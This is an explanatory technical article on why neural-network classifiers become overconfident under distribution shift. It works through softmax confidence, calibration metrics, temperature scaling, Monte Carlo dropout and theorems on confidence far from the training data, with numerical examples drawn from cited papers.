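# Overconfidence under distribution shift: softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and the cost of repeated forward passes

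## What confidence, calibration and distribution shift mean

A neural network that classifies images picks a class for each image from a fixed list and gives its choice a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence. People commonly read the confidence as the chance that the choice is right. It matters when someone has to act on a prediction without checking it, for instance when a hospital sends only the doubtful scans to a radiologist. The confidence is often about right on images like those in the training set, or can be made so with a simple correction, but it tends to be too high on images that differ from them.

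In a recent example using satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. The researchers fitted a simple classifier on top of each encoder using clear images, then tested it on images with simulated motion blur, the smear that a moving satellite leaves in the direction of flight. Average accuracy was 84% on clear images, 66% with a blur 9 pixels wide and 47% with a blur 21 pixels wide. Confidence did not fall as far. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 0.04 on clear images. Under the widest blur it reached 0.19 for encoders trained on everyday photographs and 0.33 for those trained on satellite and aerial imagery, and confidence was higher than accuracy in almost every model.

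### Logits and softmax confidence

Confidence comes out of the last step of the computation. For each class the network produces a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

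p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier with the classes forest, water and road gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier labels the image "forest", and its softmax confidence, the largest of the three probabilities, is 0.665. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 would keep the classes in the same order but raise the confidence to 0.87.

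Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −98, −99 and −100 also give a top probability of 0.665. An image that scores very low on every class can therefore get the same confidence as one that scores well. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". In addition, the exponential grows so fast that a small change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

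In the same experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel also compared the noise with real digits, and the real digit had the higher confidence in about 90% of pairs. Softmax confidence can therefore rank inputs fairly well from safe to doubtful even when it is badly wrong as a probability.

Softmax confidence is one of several easily computed scores in common use. Entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, uses all the probabilities and is highest when they are equal. For the forest image it is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, here 0.42. With language models, people often sample several answers to the same question and use the fraction that agree as the score, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. They also use stated confidence, which is the confidence level the model writes when asked for one. All of these are heuristic uncertainty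 estimates. People read them as uncertainty, but the way they are computed does not guarantee that they track error.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the predictions that a calibrated model makes at confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and the same goes for every other level:

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

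A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. These are the usual definitions, but they are not universal. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) complain that researchers in the field widely disagree about what even "probability", "uncertainty" and "calibration" mean.

A finite test set rarely has enough predictions with a confidence of exactly 0.8 to check the definition of calibration directly. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is therefore calculated by grouping predictions of similar confidence into bins. ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions.

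Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 40 right, an accuracy of 0.667 and a gap of 0.283. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.283 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.19.

Nearly all of the error comes from the predictions at 0.95, which are the ones a user would be least inclined to check.

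ECE ignores the direction of each gap. Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence shows the overall direction. Here the result is 0.83 − 0.64 = 0.19, so the model is overconfident. This difference equals the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If 34 of the 40 less confident predictions had been right, the model would have been underconfident in that bin. ECE would have risen to 0.25, while the signed difference would have fallen to 0.09.

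A model can also get a low ECE without any skill. If 700 of 1,000 satellite images show forest and 300 show water, a program that ignores the image and always answers "forest" with confidence 0.70 will be right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell forest from water. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark of uncertainty methods on shifted data, and also report the Brier score.

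The Brier score is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over all predictions. Lower scores are better. For the three-class image above, the score is 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.18 if the image shows forest and 1.02 if it shows water. Lehmann and colleagues use this definition, which gives scores from 0 to 2. Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, so raw scores from the two papers are not comparable.

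Here is the program that ignores the image next to two classifiers that do use it and that give the same answers as each other:

| Method | Right out of 1,000 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "forest", at 0.70 | 700 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, always at 0.90 | 900 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Same classifier, always at 0.99 | 900 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The overconfident classifier has the worst ECE of the three, although it is more useful than the program that ignores the image. The Brier score ranks them sensibly because it also rewards telling the classes apart. It equals the uncertainty of the labels plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a term called resolution, which rewards predictions that differ from the base rate in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the score to Brier in 1950 and this decomposition to Murphy in 1973. In the table, label uncertainty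 is 0.42 in every row. Resolution is zero for the program that ignores the image and 0.24 for both classifiers, and the overconfident classifier's miscalibration penalty is about 0.016. Because that penalty is small, a Brier score alone can hide a good deal of overconfidence, so it makes sense to read it alongside ECE.

### Overconfidence without shift, and temperature scaling

Networks can be overconfident even without distribution shift. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer, larger networks did not. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while a much older five-layer design had 4.9%. The training and test photographs came from the same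 collection. ECE was between 4% and 10% for most of the other models and datasets tested.

Guo and colleagues suggested a plausible cause, without claiming to have proved it. Training lowers a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by making the network more confident about them. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose, which means the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly.

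The finding applies to the models of its time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found several later families of image models both more accurate and better calibrated, though *V-ECE* (2026) describes the improvement as only partial. Comparing ECE figures across papers also takes some care, because they depend on the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

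Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, is still the standard low-compute correction. It divides all the network's logits by a single positive number, the temperature. This number is chosen using labelled examples that the network did not train on, so as to give their correct classes the highest probability overall (formally, to minimise the average of −log p for the correct class). The same temperature is then used for every new input. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence falls from 0.665 to 0.506. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second.

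All of this assumes that future inputs resemble the examples set aside. Lehmann and colleagues fitted each temperature on 400 clear images, as a practitioner would have to if no blurred ones were available. A temperature chosen this way may suit clear images very well, but it doesn't reflect how much blur will reduce accuracy.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. Blurred satellite images are also an example, as long as the correct label can still be recovered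 from them. Solid cloud may make the label unrecoverable, in which case even a perfect classifier should be less confident.

The relation between input and answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. An e-mail that readers once welcomed may count as spam a year later, and this change can't be detected from the e-mail alone.

Shifts also differ in where they come from. Researchers can create one artificially, by adding blur, noise or fog to test images in graded steps, or they can look for a natural one, such as photographs from a different camera, hospital or year. For example, ImageNet-C consists of synthetically damaged pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while ImageNetV2 consists of newly collected pictures, labelled by closely following the original procedure. Synthetic damage is easy to control. However, according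 to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a classifier that withstands artificial shifts does not necessarily withstand natural ones.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, and often it belongs to none of the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks whose ten classes were animals and vehicles. Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all require a correct label, so they can't be used when none of the classes fits. Researchers instead check whether confidence drops on OOD inputs, or whether it separates them from ordinary ones, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with noise and digits. Some authors use "OOD" more loosely, for any shifted data, so it is worth checking which meaning applies in a given paper.

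Good calibration on familiar data does not amount to caution on strange data, and Grefsrud and colleagues show with a small calculation that the two can even pull apart. Suppose the only data near some input is a single example, and it belongs to class 1. What probability should the next example there have of being class 1? The observed frequency is 1 out of 1, so the estimate that is unbiased in the statistical sense is 1, complete certainty from one observation. A more careful estimate adds α imaginary examples of each class before counting. With N real examples, s of them in class 1, it gives

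(s + α) / (N + 2α).

With α = 1 the estimate is 2/3, and with α = 10 it is 0.52, because the imaginary examples bias it towards one half. This bias hardly matters when there are thousands of real examples, and it is desirable when there are few or none. Calibration tests mostly use the kind of data for which real examples are plentiful, so a model can pass them even if it isn't cautious where examples are scarce.

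### Two kinds of uncertainty and the MC dropout recipe

That calculation depends on the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. For example, a blurred patch may be forest or water, and more pictures of the same quality would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A single softmax output mixes the two, so a 50–50 split between forest and water may come from an ambiguous patch or from a kind of landscape missing from the training set. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) warned that people often misread softmax output as model confidence, and that a model can be uncertain even when the output is high.

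The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a toss better than chance, and the uncertainty, which seems aleatoric, would then count as epistemic. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the answer depends on a hidden fact that the training data never reveal. More data of the same sort leaves the uncertainty unchanged, but one observation of a different sort removes it. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which scores meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD inputs about as well as scores meant for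 epistemic uncertainty, and concludes that no exact split is possible. The distinction is still useful for describing what a method is meant to measure, as long as one does not take the resulting numbers too literally.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is an attempt to get at the epistemic part with a network one already has. Dropout itself is a training technique. On each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, each with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. In ordinary use dropout is off: every unit works, and one forward pass, a single run from input to output, gives the prediction. MC dropout changes only this last stage:

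1. Leave dropout on when making predictions.
2. Run the same input through the network T times, with a fresh random selection of units off each time.
3. Average the T sets of probabilities and use the average as the prediction.
4. Measure how much the T outputs differ, for instance by their standard deviation, and read a large spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a classifier chooses between forest and water, with T = 4. For one image, the four passes give forest probabilities of 0.52, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49. For another, they give 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.05. Both average 0.50, but the standard deviation is about 0.01 for the first image and 0.43 for the second. The first image is probably ambiguous, since the passes agree on a probability near 0.50. For the second, the answer depends on which units are on, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify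 it.

Gal and Ghahramani justified the recipe by treating the random selections as samples from an approximate Bayesian distribution over the network's weights. The recipe is practical because it needs no retraining if the network was already trained with dropout. However, it needs T forward passes, while ordinary prediction needs one. They noted that the passes can run in parallel, so prediction need not take longer with enough hardware, but the total computation still grows in proportion to T.

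## Proofs about softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so distribution shift increases it whenever accuracy falls further than confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 84% of clear images right with an average confidence of 0.86, and fog lowers its accuracy to 60%. Its average confidence would have to drop to 0.62 for the gap to stay at 0.02. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this drop, because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training images. On a foggy image, the fitted function determines the output without using the correct label.

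The fitted function's output on unfamiliar inputs depends on the kind of network, and for some kinds researchers have proved how confidence behaves. The proofs are easier to follow with some background on the size of the logits, which training tends to increase.

### How training pushes the logits apart

Classifiers usually learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This loss depends on one quantity, the logit margin m. With two classes, m is the correct class's logit minus the other one. (With more classes, the logarithm of the other classes' summed exponentials takes the place of the single other logit.) Writing σ for the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

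p = σ(m) and loss = log(1 + exp(−m)).

At a margin of 2, p is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. At 4 they are 0.982 and 0.018, and at 8 they are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The classifier is correct at every one of these margins, yet a larger margin always lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

Mistakes are what hold the margin back. Imagine a two-class classifier that favours its chosen class by the same margin m on every image and is right on a fraction a of them. Its average loss is

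a · log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − a) · log(1 + exp(m)),

which is lowest when σ(m) = a, that is, when confidence equals accuracy. For a = 0.8 the best margin is 1.39. For a = 1 there is no best margin. A large network that has fitted all its training labels is in that position, even if it will get only 80% of new images right.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this in small networks learning modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Once a network classified every training example correctly, its updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowered the loss without changing any prediction. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, worked out where this growth stops. Standard 32-bit software rounds part of the gradient to zero at a margin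 of about 16.6. After they fixed this rounding error, margins in small networks kept rising unless training used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With weight decay, the margins levelled off near 18, where p is about one hundred-millionth below 1.

The choice of loss also affects the size of the logits. In experiments on small image networks, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found logits about 15 times larger after training on cross-entropy than after training on squared error. Squared error sets a definite target for each output, so overshooting it raises the loss.

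*No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that the theory of growing margins does not by itself imply poorer calibration, because accuracy may improve along with confidence. ECE rises when an already overconfident group of predictions becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Inflated logits matter under shift because they also inflate the model's confidence in its mistakes on unfamiliar images.

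### Why confidence tends to 1 far from the data

The best-known proof is in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). A ReLU network alternates linear layers with the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the same units stay on, every step in the network is linear, and the logits are f(x) = Vx + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The on/off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a. Such a function is called piecewise affine.

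Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it travels outwards along a straight ray.

1. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back into it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is row k of the matrix V. Every logit is now a straight line in α.
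3. One class, k*, has the steepest line. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k*)), summed over the other classes l.
4. Every ⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and confidence tends to 1.

The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region. The result then holds for almost every x, and the exceptions lie in directions where two classes tie exactly for the steepest line. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on V very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it unless its output were constant.

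A classifier with a single input x and logits x and −x is a simple example of the effect. For positive x, its confidence is σ(2x), which is 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.9975 at x = 3. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be more confident at 3 than anywhere in its training range. A temperature of 2 changes the confidence to σ(x), which is 0.731 at x = 1 and 0.953 at x = 3 but reaches 0.9975 at x = 6. With a temperature of 10, it reaches that value at x = 30. A fixed temperature only divides the logits by a constant, so they remain linear in x and the confidence keeps rising.

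Hein and colleagues also tested this on trained image networks by multiplying images of random noise by growing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for house numbers. They then tried a training method that lowers confidence on noise images and on the nearby variations where confidence is highest. For CIFAR-10, it lowered average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 and raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3, but large enough factors still produced near-certainty, as the theorem implies.

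The blame does not lie with softmax alone. In a radial-basis network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump fades with distance as exp(−γ · distance²). Far from all the examples every logit is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. The same paper makes this precise: with K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

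r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the bump weights of any two classes. For two classes with γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 2.5. Beyond it, confidence cannot exceed 0.51. Hein and colleagues named a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

Some newer designs fall outside the theorem without giving such a guarantee. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, keeps the logits bounded because it rescales the internal values for each input to a fixed spread. Batch normalisation takes its scale from the training data, so it does not stop a distant input from producing huge logits. Even bounded logits may still allow far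 too much confidence, since a margin of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995. The paper's remedy is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit grows with the square of the network's features and so overtakes the others far from the data.

### Bounded images and nearby shifts

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. The construction can still find overconfident predictions within that range. When they scaled up noise images and then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, each of the normally trained networks assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of the results. Because these images are contrived, the result shows that networks can be confident about meaningless inputs, but not how often a camera would produce such inputs.

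Most shifts that matter in practice also stay close to the training data. A blurred satellite image has pixel values in the same range as a clear one, and the proof gives no figure for a network's confidence on it. A remedy for distant inputs may not help with near ones. The noise-based training that worked well on noise left the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged at 0.764, although none of them belong to its ten classes. The theorem is best read as a proof that nothing in a ReLU network's design lowers its confidence as inputs move away from the training data. It doesn't predict how overconfident a network becomes under an ordinary shift, which has to be measured.

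### How uncertain weights cap confidence

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages predictions over that distribution. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that for two-class ReLU networks, a Gaussian distribution over the weights is enough to keep confidence away from 1, however far the input is from the training data.

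The one-input example shows why. The difference between its two logits is 2x. Replace the fixed 2 by an uncertain weight with mean 2 and standard deviation s. At the input x, the logit difference then has mean 2x and variance s²x². Averaging the logistic function over a Gaussian gives approximately

confidence ≈ σ(mean / √(1 + (π/8) · variance)) = σ(2x / √(1 + (π/8)s²x²)).

The mean grows in proportion to distance and the variance in proportion to distance squared, so the standard deviation grows at the same rate as the mean and their ratio approaches a constant. With s = 1, confidence levels off at about 0.96. At large distances, each possible value of the weight gives near-certainty for one class or the other, depending on its sign. Averaging these predictions therefore gives the share of weight values that favor the predicted class. About 97.7% of a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation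 1 is positive, so the exact limit is about 0.977, which the formula approximates as 0.96.

For real networks, Kristiadi and colleagues derived an upper bound on this limit and showed that uncertainty in the last layer's weights alone is sufficient. In that case the bound is

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and λ is the smallest variance the weights have in any direction. Wider uncertainty lowers the cap. It also lowers confidence on familiar inputs: in the example, s = 4 brings the distant limit down to 0.69, but it cuts confidence at x = 1 from 0.881 to 0.677.

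They tested the idea with a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the weights of an already trained network and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss there. Under the formula above, a two-class network makes the same decisions as before, so it loses no accuracy. On noise images scaled up 100 times, ordinary two-class networks had average confidences between 98.8% and 100%, and temperature scaling hardly changed that. Last-layer uncertainty lowered the averages to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% would be ideal. The researchers had chosen the width of the distribution partly to give low confidence on noise, which accounts for some of this drop. Confidence also fell on familiar data, from an average of 96.3% to 76.4% on ordinary test images in the two-class task taken from CIFAR-10.

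The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise scaled up 2,000 times, treating the last layer as uncertain cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the handwritten-digit network's confidence stayed at 99.9%. Only methods that treated all of the digit network's layers as uncertain lowered its confidence, and the best of them lowered it to 55.6%.

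So a cap below 1 can still be much too high. A second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), traces the problem to how fast the variance grows. If the variance grew with the cube of the distance, its square root would outpace the mean, the ratio would fall to zero, and each of C classes would end up with probability 1/C. The paper gets this cubic growth by adding a random function to the logits. The function has mean zero, so it doesn't change the average logits, and its variance is tiny near the training data and cubic far away. The table applies each idea to the one-input example, using the approximate formula and, in the last row, an extra variance of 0.1x³.

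| Confidence at distance x | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 | x = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Fixed weight, temperature 2 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Uncertain weight, s = 1 | 0.845 | 0.944 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Uncertain weight, s = 4 | 0.677 | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Uncertain weight, s = 1, with cubic variance | 0.842 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.724 | 0.5 |

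Even in the last row, confidence is higher at x = 3 than at x = 1. The guarantee applies to the limit, and Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version of the method has little effect close to the data. They therefore added the same kind of variance inside the hidden layers and tested the result on real unfamiliar images, using a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images. For the digit network, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the method on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2% but made calibration on ordinary images slightly worse.

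### Why a temperature fitted on old data does not transfer

Far from the data, temperature scaling fails because of the shape of the logits. Under milder shifts, a suitable temperature may well exist, but it can't be determined from the old data. If the earlier classifier, which has the same margin on every image, is right on 80% of the held-out examples, temperature scaling will set its confidence to 0.8. Next month's images may be just as easy, or they may cut its accuracy to 50%. The fitted temperature is the same in both cases because the held-out examples are the same, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. More examples of the old kind would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

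Measurements fit this argument. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ECE of satellite encoders under simulated cloud rose from 0.400 to 0.403 after temperature scaling. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a temperature fitted on one chest X-ray collection raised confidence on wrong predictions when applied to another.

Unlabelled images from the new setting add information, at least under covariate shift. They make it possible to give more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs and calibrate on the weighted set. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this importance weighting can recover the error on the new data only if the old data cover every kind of input that now occurs. If the old images are all clear, for example, there are no heavily blurred ones to give weight to. Even with some overlap, a few old examples may carry nearly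 all the weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

### Which way covariate shift moves the gap

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derived the direction of the error for one simple family of models. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In Bahi's model there are two equally common classes, and the logit t follows a Gaussian with variance v around +b for one class and −b for the other. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a prediction is right:

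confidence = σ(t), chance of being right = σ(κt), with κ = 2b / v.

The model is calibrated if the calibration slope κ equals 1, overconfident if κ is less than 1, and underconfident if κ is greater than 1. The ideal temperature is 1/κ.

Suppose b = 2 and v = 4, so that κ = 1. Accuracy and average confidence are then both 0.84. If noise in the new data doubles the variance to 8, κ falls to 0.5. A prediction with a logit of 2 still has a confidence of 0.881, but its chance of being right is now only 0.731. Over all predictions, accuracy drops to 0.76 while average confidence rises to about 0.86, because the wider spread makes large logits more common.

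Bahi's proposition on covariate shift generalises the example. Adding noise to the features leaves b alone and can only raise v, so it pushes a frozen, previously calibrated model only towards overconfidence. The exact slope is

κ = c / (c + γ), with c = 4h(1 − h)ρ + 1,

where γ is the variance of the added noise relative to the original noise, h is the share of links that join nodes of the same class, and ρ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise. With h = 0.8 and ρ = 1, c is 1.64, so added noise with 1.64 times the original variance halves the slope.

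The result depends on strong assumptions: a linear model with the best possible weights, Gaussian features, many neighbours per node, and a shift that only adds zero-mean noise. Cleaner data would move the gap in the opposite direction. A rise in h would do the same, because neighbours would become more informative than the model's confidence reflects. With ρ = 1, raising h from 0.8 to 0.9 increases κ to 1.6, which means the model is underconfident.

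On five real graphs, Bahi found that the gap moved steadily towards overconfidence as the noise grew. It went from −0.07 to +0.57 on roman-empire, a graph with 18 classes, and from +0.07 to +0.29 on minesweeper. These results support a constant direction of movement, but not the paper's description of the gap as never changing sign, because the roman-empire model started out underconfident, as some newer image models do.

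In the same experiments, a single temperature fitted with labels from the shifted graph brought ECE to 0.024 or less in every case. Finding a good temperature without those labels was much harder. Bahi's method estimates accuracy from the model's own outputs and sets the temperature to match. For one graph, it estimated an accuracy of 0.81 when the true accuracy was 0.38, and ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

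A more general result shows that covariate shift need not harm calibration at all. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a model's calibration to carry over. For a single confidence score it amounts to this. Collect all the inputs to which the model gives confidence s, and average their true chances of being right. The average must be the same in the old and the new data, for every s. In symbols,

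E_old[P(right | x) | confidence = s] = E_new[P(right | x) | confidence = s].

The two sets of inputs may otherwise look completely different. In the paper's example, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in the old data and on +0.5 in the new. Both the model's score and the true class probability depend only on distance from zero. Inputs at −1 and +1 both get a score of 0.75 and have a true probability of 0.5, so the model is off by 0.25 at that score, and replacing some of the −1 inputs with +1 inputs doesn't change this error.

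The condition fails when inputs with the same confidence include both easy and hard ones, and their proportions change. Suppose a satellite classifier gives 0.9 confidence to both clear images, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hazy ones, which it gets right 60% of the time. If six in seven of these images are clear, accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence exactly. If half are hazy, accuracy falls to 77.5% and the model is overconfident. If none are hazy, accuracy is 95% and the model is underconfident. The network and the relation between image and label are the same in all three cases. The general theory therefore allows both overconfidence and underconfidence, and Bahi's one-way result depends on the shift being added noise.

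Dong and colleagues turned the condition into a training objective, which needs unlabelled data from the new setting. It also needs the true class probabilities, which are unknown, so the researchers estimate them with an additional output layer trained on the old labels. Like the original classifier, this estimate may not hold on inputs that the old data did not cover.

### The case for softmax confidence

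In practice, softmax confidence is moderately good at spotting unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot rise with every kind of unfamiliarity. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why it works as well as it does in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%. Softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% across common image datasets and networks, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

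Pearce and colleagues trace this to two tendencies of trained networks. The first involves the last layer, which has a weight vector for each class and computes a logit by comparing that vector with the image's features. Training tends to make these vectors equally long and spread them evenly in all directions. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this arrangement minimises the loss, and that it leaves a large region of feature space where confidence is low. To test this, they froze the last layer of a digit classifier in poorer arrangements and trained the rest of the network around it. Accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but the network became much worse at telling pictures of clothing from digits.

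The other habit is filtering. The deeper layers of a network learn to respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and unfamiliar images contain few of these features or combine them oddly. If biases are negligible, the logit of class i is

‖w_i‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ_i,

where w_i is the weight vector of the class, z is the feature vector of the image and θ_i is the angle between them. A weak response makes ‖z‖ small, which has the same effect as a high temperature. An odd combination of features matches no class well, so even the largest cosine is low. When the researchers fed more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a small digit classifier, the patterns with the highest confidence all had something of the shape of a digit.

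From this standpoint, examples like the classifier with logits x and −x are misleading. When the input is a single number, there are no features to extract, and the obvious way to make an unusual input is to magnify a normal one. Hein's theorem is about such magnified inputs. They are not an obvious concern for images, since pixel values are bounded, and it is debatable whether a digit drawn with brighter ink should count as unfamiliar.

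Pearce and colleagues also measured why detection fails. They trained networks on five datasets and tested each network on the other four. Entropy, computed from the softmax output, had an average AUROC of 88.4%. Replacing the softmax output with an estimate of how common an image's features were in the training data raised this to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to unfamiliar images whose features fall where softmax is overconfident, and to training images that have low confidence because they are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, which means that the network gives some unfamiliar images the same final features as ordinary ones. This split assumes that their estimate of how common the features were is accurate, and it varies a lot between networks. Overlap accounted for 17.5 points in the CIFAR-100 network but only 1.5 in one trained on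 pictures of clothing, where the other causes accounted for 9.7. Overlap almost disappeared in networks that had first trained on a large general image collection.

Overlap also limits Bayesian last layers, since they use the same features. In the first paper by Kristiadi and colleagues, last-layer uncertainty raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC from 10.9% to 100% on the hugely magnified noise, but only from 95.8% to 96.4% on photographs of house numbers, where there was little room for improvement.

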